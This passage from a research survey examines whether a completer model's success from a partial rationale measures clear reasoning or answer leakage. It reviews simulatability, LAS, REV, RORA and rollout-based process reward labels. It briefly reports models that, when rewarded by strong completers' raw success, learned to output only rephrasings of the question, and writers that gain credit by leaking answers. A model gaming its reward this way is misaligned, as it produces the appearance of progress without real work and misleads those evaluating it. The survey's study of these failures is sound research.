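# Does a completer model's success from a partial rationale measure clarity or answer leakage?

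## What completer success measures and how a rationale can earn it

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a problem in mathematics, science or logic. This written reasoning is called a rationale; research papers also call it a chain of thought, a trace or an explanation. Its quality matters because people and monitoring software read rationales to catch mistakes or misbehaviour, and developers train small models on the rationales of large ones. Quality is hard to score because human graders are slow and expensive, and a model that grades the text may give high marks to prose that only looks orderly.

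One alternative is a behavioural test that gives the first part of a rationale to a different model and checks whether that model reaches the right answer. If it often does, the partial rationale probably helped. Several research groups now use this test to judge rationales, label individual steps or train models, and some take a high success rate as a sign that the reasoning is clear. That interpretation is partly right, but the easiest way for a partial rationale to raise the success rate is to give away the answer.

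### The procedure on one short problem

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 whose leading coefficient is 1. Three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to find p(0) + p(4). The writer (the model that produces the rationale) begins by factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r), where r is the unknown fourth root. If we cut the rationale there, the text before the cut is the prefix. A second model, the completer, receives the question and the prefix and continues to a final answer. Each continuation sampled from the completer is a rollout.

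In the illustration, three rollouts end in 24, 24 and 20. The correct answer is 24, because p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, and the unknown root r cancels when they are added. Two of the three rollouts succeed, so the prefix scores 2/3.

In general, the completer success of a prefix h is

S(h) = P(correct | question, h),

where the probability comes from the randomness in the completer's sampling. Nobody can observe S(h) directly. Researchers run N rollouts, count the M that end in the correct answer, and use M/N as the estimate (as a label for a single step, that fraction is "soft"; a "hard" label marks the step as good if even one rollout succeeds). The estimate can be rough. With eight rollouts, the number Wang and colleagues used, and a true success rate of 0.4, its standard error is about 0.17. Averaging over thousands of questions washes most of that noise out, but a label on one step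 keeps all of it.

S(h) depends on both the text and the completer, so the same text can score differently with a different completer. The score also depends on whether the completer must answer immediately or may continue reasoning first, which Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied in *Reasoning that Travels*.

A raw score therefore needs something to compare it with. Base success, S(∅), is the completer's success on the same question with no rationale at all, and the gain is the difference:

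gain(h) = S(h) − S(∅).

A completer success of 0.90 is a large gain if the completer scores 0.30 without the prefix, but no measurable gain if it already scores 0.90 alone. The gain can also be negative, when a prefix misleads the completer.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction one step at a time. The progress of a step is the completer's success just after the step minus its success just before. The progress of all the steps in a prefix adds up to the gain of the whole prefix, because the intermediate terms cancel. In one of the paper's illustrations, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can have a higher raw score than a step that raises it by 0.20. This happens because the first step started from a more promising position, and ranking steps by raw success would then keep the harmful one.

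### Why a high score might mean clear reasoning

Clarity, in the ordinary sense, is how well a text lets a reader see and check why each step follows. A capable writer can work out a step without writing it down. In the polynomial problem, the writer might jump from the factored form to the remark that r makes no difference. A strong reader fills that gap without noticing it, but a weak one may get stuck. So a weak completer's repeated success is some evidence that the rationale includes the steps it needed.

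*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) puts the idea more broadly, drawing on human learning, where good reasoning must be both correct and explainable so that other people can reliably follow it. If such reasoning is cut off partway, someone else should be able to continue it. The paper calls this property transferability and defines it as the extent to which a second model can complete a prefix of the reasoning to a correct answer.

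Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) make a more practical case in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. The reader who needs a legible rationale is often a weak model, such as a cheap monitor overseeing a stronger system or a small student learning from one. A human expert or a powerful AI judge may not notice what makes a rationale hard for such a model to use, so having the weak model try to use it is a more direct test. I think this good but limited argument is the best one for the measure.

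Roytburg and colleagues also describe a case where efficiency measures fail, a one-line rationale that gives the answer as 5. It is short, repeats nothing and never backtracks, yet hardly anyone would call it reasoning. Completer success scores this line highly too, since a completer that receives it will nearly always answer 5. To address this, they add a second measure that falls when a writer's successes all arrive at one point in the text.

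Part of the disagreement is about what "legibility" means. Roytburg and colleagues define it as how easily a smaller model can engage with the intermediate steps. Completer success measures legibility in this sense almost directly, but a high score doesn't imply clarity in the ordinary sense, where the reader can also check the steps.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legible reasoning as clear and easy to check, and divides checkability into two parts. Completeness means that the writer produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects incorrect solutions, including those from a model trying to fool it. Completer success roughly corresponds to completeness but has no counterpart to soundness, because the completer never has to reject anything in the basic procedure.

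Experiments by Kirchner and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that the two properties improve together. When they trained a model on grade-school maths purely for correct answers, its accuracy rose but people working under time pressure found its solutions harder to evaluate. That reward depended on the writer's own answer, so the result doesn't settle what happens when the reward depends on a completer's answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second "translator" model to turn the solution into a form that a weaker system can check.

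A model can also use a text without checking it. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had models plant an error in their own rationales, then gave the damaged rationales to other models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the damaged rationales overturned about 49% of the answers that the receiving models had got right on their own. The prompt told those models to use the supplied logic, so a neutral prompt might well produce a lower figure. Even so, if a completer follows bad reasoning this readily, its success with good reasoning is weak evidence that the good reasoning was easy to check.

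In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) separate two further properties that completer success doesn't distinguish. They use "legibility" to mean whether a human can read and follow the text, and "coverage" to mean whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A rationale in a language the user can't read has no legibility but can still have full coverage, and a completer trained on both languages would have no difficulty with it. If a readable rationale is missing its key paragraph, its coverage drops, but a strong completer may fill in the missing reasoning and score just as well.

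Usefulness and checkability overlap, but neither implies the other. A rationale that only states that the answer is 24 is extremely useful to a completer but gives a reader no reasoning to check. A careful proof in unusual notation may be easy for a specialist to verify but useless to a very small model.

### Four sources of a high score

The most welcome source of completer success is real progress, where the prefix contains work that the completer would often have got wrong. It might give a good representation of the problem, an equation the completer might not have derived, or a case it might have forgotten to rule out. In the polynomial problem, the factored form turns a list of roots into an expression that anyone can evaluate at 0 and at 4. This kind of help is scaffolding, which lets the completer reason its way to an answer the text has not yet given. Success from scaffolding shows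 that the content was valuable, but the explanation around it may still be poor. For example, if the prefix asserts p(4) = 24 − 6r with no derivation, the completer can use the equation just as well as if the writer had explained it.

The obvious objection to using completer success as a measure of clarity is that the success may come from answer leakage. A prefix leaks when it states the answer or hints at it so strongly that no further reasoning is needed. Cheng and colleagues use a narrower definition that is easier to detect, in which leakage begins where the rationale first explicitly reveals the correct final answer. For competition problems with whole-number answers, they look for the answer as a standalone number in the text.

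The polynomial problem shows that it can be hard to tell when a rationale leaks its answer. A prefix that ends with "6r + 24 − 6r" has not stated the answer, but all that remains is to cancel two terms. Whether that counts as a hint or as the last step of supporting reasoning is a judgement call. A simple text search for the answer, 24, would flag leakage too early, because the number also appears in p(4) = 24 − 6r, where it is only the constant term. Some answers also have several parts, as in logic puzzles where the solver must fill in a grid. A rationale can partially leak such an answer by stating half of the grid and leaving the rest open.

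Once a rationale states the answer, the completer can succeed by copying it, so its success gives almost no information about the reasoning that came before. This leakage is not a fault in the rationale, since a complete solution should reach its answer, whether it is explained well or badly.

Familiar wording is a less obvious source of success, because a completer may do better with text that resembles its training data. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this with a completer from the Qwen family. On a subset of maths problems, it gave every writer a higher score than a small completer from another family did. The average rise was 0.33 for the four Qwen-based writers and 0.24 for the other eight, and the Qwen-based writers gained two places in the ranking on average. They gained one place on the science problems and half a place on the law-school problems. Four writers is a small group,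 so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the effect. But a template that one completer recognises can raise the score without helping a human reader or a completer from another family.

Completer success also depends on the completer's own ability. If it can do the hard steps itself, it can succeed even when the rationale omits them. Setlur and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a step only restates the question. A strong completer succeeds with or without this step, so the step's raw score is high even though it adds nothing. When they trained models using strong completers' raw success as the reward, the models learned to produce only rephrasings of the question and failed to solve it. Very weak completers are no better for distinguishing between steps, because they fail after nearly every one.

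Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often a rationale corrected an answer that the receiving model had got wrong on its own. On GSM8K, this rate varied by 50 percentage points across seven receiving models but by only 6 points across four rationale writers. A usefulness figure from one completer may therefore reflect the choice of completer more than the quality of the text.

Subtracting base success removes the success a completer would have had without the prefix, so the restated question gets a gain of about zero. It doesn't correct for leakage, which produces the largest gain available, or for familiar wording, because that wording helps only once the prefix is there.

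### Leaving the hard step to the completer

A writer could do only the easy parts and still get credit when the completer fills in the hard part. Whether this works depends on the completer, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose a problem takes three steps, which can be done in any order. The completer gets each of the two easy steps right with probability 0.95 and the hard one with probability 0.4. If the steps are independent and the answer is correct only when all three are right, its base success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.361. A strong completer gets the same steps right with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97.

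| What the prefix supplies | Weak completer: success | Weak completer: gain | Strong completer: success | Strong completer: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.361 | 0 | 0.951 | 0 |
| Both easy steps | 0.40 | 0.039 | 0.970 | 0.019 |
| The hard step only | 0.9025 | 0.542 | 0.980 | 0.029 |
| The answer | near 1 | about 0.64 | near 1 | about 0.05 |

With the weak completer, the evasive writer's two correct steps raise success only from 0.361 to 0.40, because the completer still has to do the hard step, which it usually fails. A writer that does the hard step first raises success to 0.9025. Raw success from a weak completer therefore scores a writer lower for postponing the hard step, as a measure of useful reasoning should.

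With the strong completer, the penalty almost vanishes. The evasive writer scores 0.970 and the helpful one 0.980, a difference that would be hard to detect given sampling noise. Turning the success rate into a yes-or-no label has a similar effect even when the completer is weak. If one success in eight rollouts is enough to pass, the prefix with only the easy steps passes about 98% of the time, and an empty prefix about 97%. Postponed work is therefore a concern mainly with strong completers or generous thresholds, and much less with average raw success from weak completers.

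A low score can reflect the difficulty of the remaining work rather than an error in the partial rationale. If the hard step were so much harder that the completer managed it only once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts would fail about 92% of the time, even after two correct easy steps. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that, in practice, the completer may miss the answer on hard questions even though the step before the cut was right.

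The last row of the table matters most for leakage. With both completers, a rationale that states the answer scores higher than one that does the hard step, and stating the answer takes only a few words once the writer has it.

### Separating the score before and after the answer appears

Since leakage can dominate a score, it helps to split the prefixes into those that contain the answer and those that don't. Let ℓ be the share of a writer's prefixes that contain it, e the completer's average success on those, and s its average success on the rest. The writer's overall score is

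S = ℓe + (1 − ℓ)s.

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any writer and any completer as long as someone can decide which prefixes contain the answer. e is usually slightly below 1, because completers sometimes miscopy an answer or reason their way to a different one.

Suppose Writer A rarely gives the answer away before the cut (ℓ = 0.1, e = 0.98, s = 0.78), while Writer B usually does (ℓ = 0.7, e = 0.98, s = 0.38).

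A: 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.098 + 0.702 = 0.80

B: 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.686 + 0.114 = 0.80

Writers A and B have the same overall score. If base success is 0.361, as in the three-step example, the gain before the answer appears is about 0.42 for A and 0.02 for B. About 12% of A's score and 86% of B's comes from prefixes that already contain the answer. The overall scores don't show that B's rationales barely help until they give the answer.

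Real writers are less extreme, but the difference can still change a ranking. When Roytburg and colleagues dropped the prefixes in which a detector had found the answer, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first place to sixth among twelve writers on competition maths.

However, s is not the score a writer would have earned with the answer deleted from its text, because the prefixes without the answer are a selected group. Writers plausibly state the answer sooner on easy questions, so the remaining prefixes may come disproportionately from hard ones. They also tend to come from earlier in the rationale, where the completer has less reasoning to use.

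Because of this selection, writer B's answer-free prefixes could help more than the simple comparison suggests. Suppose they come from questions on which the completer's base success is only 0.10, and the other prefixes come from questions where it is about 0.47. The overall base is still 0.361, so the simple comparison still finds a gain of 0.02. But on the hard questions, B's prefixes would raise success from 0.10 to 0.38, a gain of 0.28. To avoid this error, researchers can compute base success on the same questions that supply the answer-free prefixes, and compare writers at similar points in their rationales. A more direct test is to remove the answer from a prefix that contains it and run the completer again on what is left.

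## Label leakage in earlier tests of written explanations

Researchers were already addressing answer leakage in 2020, in tests that used whole explanations rather than prefixes. The explanations were usually a sentence or two long and came with multiple-choice questions. Each answer was a label from a short list, so this literature calls the problem label leakage. CommonsenseQA, for example, asks about everyday situations, such as where people keep old pictures. SNLI asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written explanations for both datasets, released as CoS-E and e-SNLI.

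### Simulatability and Rationale Quality

The tests grew out of simulatability, the extent to which an observer can predict a model's output. By this measure, a good explanation makes the output easier to predict. The observers were originally people, but *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the small language model T5 as a cheaper stand-in. T5 did the same job as the completer, except that it had to predict the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and it did so without reasoning first.

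Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, switched the target to the correct answer. Their Rationale Quality score is

Rationale Quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone.

This measure is the same gain averaged over a test set, with a whole explanation in place of a prefix. Human-written explanations scored 7.8 points on e-SNLI and 19.1 on the version of CoS-E with five answer options. Explanations that T5 wrote alongside its own answers scored −0.9 on e-SNLI and −6.1 on CoS-E.

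Much of the gain from human-written explanations could be leakage. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to pick the label from the explanation without the question. It was right 97.7% of the time on e-SNLI, and adding the question raised its accuracy only to 98.7%. On CoS-E, which has five answer options, T5 was right 68.6% of the time with the explanation but no question, compared with about 62% with the question but no explanation.

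In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,221 of these CoS-E explanations by hand. About 45% leaked the answer and added no background knowledge. One of these explained "discount store" as "discount shop retail shop". Only 5% added background knowledge without leaking. Most of the rest did neither, and 119 of the explanations were the same sentence about rivers and valleys.

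Sun and colleagues then trained T5 with explanations for 5% of the training questions. It scored 89% on questions where the explanation only leaked the answer and 60% on those where it only gave background. The second figure comes from only 59 questions, which may also have been harder, but the gap is large.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed rules for judging these scores. The first rule is that the bare predicted label should get the highest score, because nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. They conceded that a bare label gives very little information about anyone's reasoning, and concluded that future work should move beyond this kind of score.

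### Splitting the examples by leakage

Hase and colleagues had already proposed a correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). For each example, T5 predicts the label three times: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone and from the explanation alone. (During training they randomly hid the question or the explanation, so that one model could do all three.) If T5 gets the label from the explanation alone, the example counts as leaking. LAS is then the plain average of the gains in the two groups:

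LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group).

The equal weights matter because leaks are common. By this test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leaked. An ordinary average over all examples would mostly reflect the leaking ones.

A made-up example with 100 questions shows how LAS can reverse a ranking. Each arrow goes from the number of questions the completer answers correctly without the explanation to the number it answers correctly with it.

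| | Writer C | Writer D |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 90 | 50 |
| Correct answers in that group | 63 → 90 (+30 points) | 35 → 49 (+28 points) |
| Non-leaking explanations | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers in that group | 2 → 1 (−10 points) | 30 → 36 (+12 points) |
| Gain over all 100 questions | +26 points | +20 points |
| LAS | 10 | 20 |

Writer C wins on plain gain but loses on LAS because its few explanations that don't give away the label are slightly misleading. This result is fragile, since one more correct answer on Writer C's ten non-leaking explanations would raise its LAS from 10 to 15.

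Hase and colleagues found that accuracy and leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) ranked two sources of explanations in opposite orders on a three-option version of CommonsenseQA. The completer reached 92.3% accuracy with explanations from a T5-based writer that chose a label first and then justified it, and 90.1% with human-written explanations. But the T5-based writer's LAS was −1.3, while the human LAS was 14.73. The human-written explanations had the higher LAS in all three training runs.

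On SNLI, the human-written explanations had a LAS of 4.31. People wrote the explanations behind this score and the 14.73, but T5 read them, so neither score measures a gain by human readers. When RoBERTa, another language model, was the completer, the SNLI score fell to −1.09, although the uncertainty around both SNLI scores is wide.

Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 examples to compare its results with those of human readers. Their leakage judgements had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, and their example-level gains had a correlation of only 0.29. The human readers got the label from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 examples that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The researchers had balanced the sample, so this share may differ in the full data.

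LAS can catch hints as well as literal statements of the label. For example, one SNLI explanation says that you can't infer the men are at church. The word "neutral" never appears, but T5 correctly predicts that label from the explanation alone. The same test also flags lucky guesses, and a random guess among three labels would be right about a third of the time.

The bigger weakness is that LAS groups explanations whose reasoning leads to the label with those that only state it, and counts the completer's full gain from both. LAS therefore limits the weight of leaking explanations as a group but doesn't separate the good ones from the uninformative ones. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

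Hase and colleagues didn't regard leakage as a fault in itself, and neither did their crowd workers. Of the measures they compared with the workers' quality ratings, the best predictor was whether T5 could infer the label from the explanation alone. LAS did not predict the ratings well. This may mean raters are easily impressed by a stated answer, or just that good explanations usually state their conclusion.

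They also trained writers to help the completer, penalizing explanations that were enough on their own to give away the answer. For the T5-based writer in the reversal above, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

### Comparing with an explanation that only restates the label

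Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline instead. They turned each question and its label into a single statement, which they call a vacuous rationale. For the question of where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, with the label "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One T5 model learned to predict the label from this statement b, and a second learned to predict it from b together with the explanation r. The score is

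REV = log P(label | r, b) − log P(label | b).

An explanation that only repeats the vacuous statement b should get a REV score of about zero, and one that points to a different label should score below zero. Chen and colleagues tested this on ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. The vacuous statements scored high on LAS and Rationale Quality but low on REV. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while the other two measures swapped the bottom two.

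Chen and colleagues also tested 250 sentences from a knowledge base that mention the right label but don't explain it. These had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human-written explanations of the same labels. Some, however, scored almost as high as the human explanation. For a question about where to put a car near your house, the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, and the human explanation scored 0.48. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't measure factual truth and can give a high score to a rationale that supports a wrong answer well.

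A more basic problem is that b already contains the answer. If the first model gives the label a probability of 0.99 from b alone, even a perfect explanation can add only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. This matters much more for yes/no questions than for ECQA, where the model isn't given the list of options and can't reliably identify which words in the statement were the label.

### Finding and discounting the leaking words

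Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to remove the influence of the leaking words while keeping the rest of the explanation. Their method has three stages:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. An attribution method measures how much each word contributes to the prediction, and words with a high average contribution across the dataset become suspects. A small model suits this job because it tends to pick up shortcuts like the word "True" and can't follow much reasoning.
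2. A second model rewrites the suspect words once for each possible label. "The answer is True" gets a twin that reads "The answer is False", but the correct label for the example stays the same.
3. The completer trains on all the versions together, with a penalty if the best way to predict the label differs between versions. The suspect words now point in different directions, so the completer learns to rely on the other words.

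The RORA score is the average of log P(label | question, explanation) − log P(label | question). This specially trained completer computes the first probability using the original explanations.

Blanking out words that may leak the label works badly because the blank is a clue. In English, a blank before the main verb, together with a mismatch in tense, probably hides a negation. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models could use such clues.

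They tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared explanations like this with three altered versions. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

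| Measure | Facts | Facts, then the answer | Question and answer as one statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Rationale Quality gives the bare answer almost three times the score of the facts. REV also scores the bare answer highest, and LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks. Only RORA scores the facts well above both kinds of restatement. When Jiang and colleagues removed RORA's three stages from its score, the bare answer's score rose to 0.673. That is close to ln 2 (about 0.693), the total uncertainty of a coin toss, so the bare answer provided nearly all the information the completer could gain.

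RORA also works best with explanations that properly end in their label. Adding the answer to the facts raises the score only from 0.115 to 0.119, and on ECQA only from 1.30 to 1.33. RORA has more trouble with paraphrase. On ECQA the answer alone scores only 0.025, but the question and answer rewritten as one statement score 0.325, a quarter of the score for a real explanation.

RORA probably misses some hints as well. It averages each word's contribution over the whole dataset, so it may not detect a clue that gives away the answer to one question and appears nowhere else. It may also mistake part of the argument for leakage, because a word like "cannot" may both predict the label and belong to the reasoning. For individual StrategyQA explanations, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements of how much new information the explanations gave, compared with 0.05 for REV.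 This is a clear improvement, but most of the variation in human judgement remains unexplained.

### Low scores for useful explanations

These corrections mostly address scores that are too high, but a completer can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Sun and colleagues reported gains of −13.1 points for explanations that T5 generated after training on CoS-E and −12.36 points after training on ECQA. These results don't show that the measure was unfair, because human raters also found useful background knowledge less often in the generated explanations than in the human-written ones.

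QuaRTz is a better example because each question comes with a general statement that helps with the answer without giving it away. For instance, a question about whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks comes with the statement that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. A T5 model trained without these statements answered 70.9% of the questions correctly without them. When Sun and colleagues gave it the statements, its accuracy fell to 38.3%. Another T5 model trained with the statements reached 81.5% when it received them.

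The same statements therefore score either 32.6 points below or 10.6 points above the same 70.9% baseline, depending only on whether the completer had learned to use them. A low score may mean that the completer hasn't learned to use the text.

Training the completer on explanations can cause a different kind of leak. ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first and then dismiss the others. After training with only 5% of them in their original order, T5 scored 93.9% on test explanations in that order but 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. RORA looks for suspicious words, so it isn't designed to detect clues in sentence order.

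### From whole explanations to prefixes

A whole explanation usually contains its label, so LAS, REV and RORA need an indirect way to estimate how much the rest of the text helps. A prefix can stop before the answer appears, so Roytburg and colleagues separately score the prefixes that don't contain the answer. The answers are also often numbers rather than choices from a short list, so lucky guesses matter less.

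However, LAS's test for leakage is harder to interpret when the completer is allowed to keep reasoning. LAS would count the polynomial prefix that stops at "6r + 24 − 6r" as leaking, because a completer can get from there to 24 without seeing the question. Making the completer answer immediately would better show whether the prefix states the answer, since copying a stated answer takes no reasoning. But a strong model can cancel two terms without writing out the step, so the result would still depend on the completer.

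The choice between a trained and an untrained completer also arises with prefixes. A completer that has never trained on a writer's rationales can't have learned that writer's habits, such as always discussing the correct option first. But it may fail to use a good prefix if the form is unfamiliar, as T5 did with the QuaRTz statements.

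## Step labels made from a completer's rollouts

The prefix test gives a score at each cut point in a rationale, so it can also grade individual steps. Researchers mostly use these grades to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. (An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution.) PRMs help pick the best of several candidate solutions and can supply rewards during a writer's training. Training a PRM requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive.

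### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they cut the solution just after it and run rollouts from there. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using a 7-billion-parameter completer. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since hard labels need only two special tokens ("has potential" and "no potential") and work with ordinary language-model training. Soft labels produced a PRM of about the same quality.

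The labels helped choose answers. On 500 competition problems, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from LLaMA2-70B and kept the one whose weakest step had the highest score. This was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

Running rollouts from every step is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search to find the first error. Its method, OmegaPRM, starts with an incorrect solution and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. An eight-step solution then needs about three rounds of rollouts instead of eight. But if the completer recovers from an error in the first half, the search moves past it and labels a later step as the first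 error.

### Postponed difficulty under hard labels

If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability S, the chance that N rollouts produce a "good" hard label is 1 − (1 − S)^N. The table shows this chance for the weak completer in the three-step example. The last column adds a prefix containing a mistake, from which the completer recovers one time in ten.

| Rollouts | Empty prefix | Both easy steps | Hard step only | Wrong step |
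|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 83% | 87% | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 8 | 97% | 98% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A PRM that perfectly learned hard labels from eight rollouts would score the empty prefix at 0.97, the prefix with both easy steps at 0.98 and the prefix with the hard step at almost exactly 1. The soft labels for the same prefixes average 0.36, 0.40 and 0.90. So a writer that puts off the hard step loses about 0.5 under soft labels but only about 0.02 under hard ones.

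Extra rollouts make a soft label more precise but a hard label less informative, because almost any prefix eventually succeeds. The last column suggests why they also cause hard labels to mark wrong steps as correct. Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and less accurate with more, a decline they attributed to false positives.

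Hard labels are reasonable here if the aim is to find errors. An empty prefix contains no mistake, and neither does one with two correct easy steps, so "good" is the right label for both. The label is a problem only when someone takes it as a sign that the step helped or that the writer explained it well.

In the same check, Wang and colleagues trained one completer without the questions that the 160 steps came from, and its labels were markedly worse. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That makes sense for catching errors, since a completer that knows the question fails less often after a correct step. But its success is weaker evidence of clarity, because it may partly be remembering the solution instead of using what the text supplied.

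### Future success and step correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that rollout labels train a value model instead of a process reward model. A process reward model should judge whether the step itself is correct. A value model predicts whether the solution will succeed from that step, which also depends on who continues it. Rollouts measure this chance of success, so they mislead about a step's correctness whenever a completer repairs a wrong step or fails after a correct one.

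To see how much this matters, the team at Alibaba labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step directly. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, a public set of human step judgements. They then tested all three on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. The last column shows how often each PRM picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven other test sets.

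| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K (F1) | MATH (F1) | OlympiadBench (F1) | Omni-MATH (F1) | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollouts did best on school arithmetic and far worse than the alternatives on olympiad problems, where the completer is more likely to fail after a correct step. The comparison with the judge is cleaner than the one with human labels because the judge and the rollouts labeled the same solutions. The human labels in PRM800K cover different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the data.

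The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are about a point, and a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Picking from eight candidates rewards a PRM for choosing a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions among its Omni-MATH problems. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the same base model trained on PRM800K.

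Of the paper's figures, 1.2% is the strongest evidence against the idea that rollout labels track clear reasoning. It concerns rationales with flawed steps but correct final answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that PRMs drift towards judging outcomes. A solution's score usually depends heavily on its lowest-scoring step. In four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, that step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drift to developers tuning PRMs only for picking answers.

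Rollout labels would push in this direction anyway. Once a solution has stated its answer, the completer will usually repeat it, so the label on the last step mostly records whether the answer is right. This leakage in the training labels can't explain all four cases, because two of the PRMs learned from labels on whole solutions, not from rollouts.

A stricter threshold would expose postponed difficulty, but it makes the labels worse for finding errors. If a step needed at least five successes in eight, the prefix with both easy steps would pass about 17% of the time and the prefix with the hard step more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths, and their PRMs got worse at both tasks as the threshold rose. This is probably because a strict threshold marks many correct steps on hard problems as wrong. They recommend counting a step as correct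 if any rollout succeeds.

Adding a model judge did help. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them matched the judge-trained PRM on ProcessBench. Trained on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million solutions, their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5.

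### Labels that depend on the completer

A stronger completer doesn't solve the problem, because it also repairs more mistakes. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of 61% to 67%. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter completer agreed 63% of the time, slightly less often than those from a maths-trained completer with 1.5 billion parameters. All are well below the 86% that Wang and colleagues reported, though the two checks used different problems and Wang's covered only 160 steps.

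Xie and colleagues then used a judge model to check whether each successful rollout had explicitly corrected the step in question, and counted those that had as failures. For one 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement with the human labels rose from 61% to 71% with the better of two judges. The judge can detect only explicit corrections, so a bad step may still look good if the completer ignores it and starts over.

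To see where the errors fall, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, used four completers to label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step. They compared the first error each completer found with the one human annotators had marked. They also measured each completer's base success on every question from 16 attempts, which they call self-confidence.

When base success was low, the labels tended to place the error too early, because the completers failed even after correct steps. Labels placed the error too late when a completer recovered from the real error. With the stronger Qwen completer, these late labels clustered on questions it usually solved alone, while with a Llama completer they were spread more evenly. Overall, labels were most reliable where base success was high.

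Ding and colleagues use this in two ways. They run rollouts only on questions where the completer is fairly competent, and for steps near the suspected error they replace the hard label with

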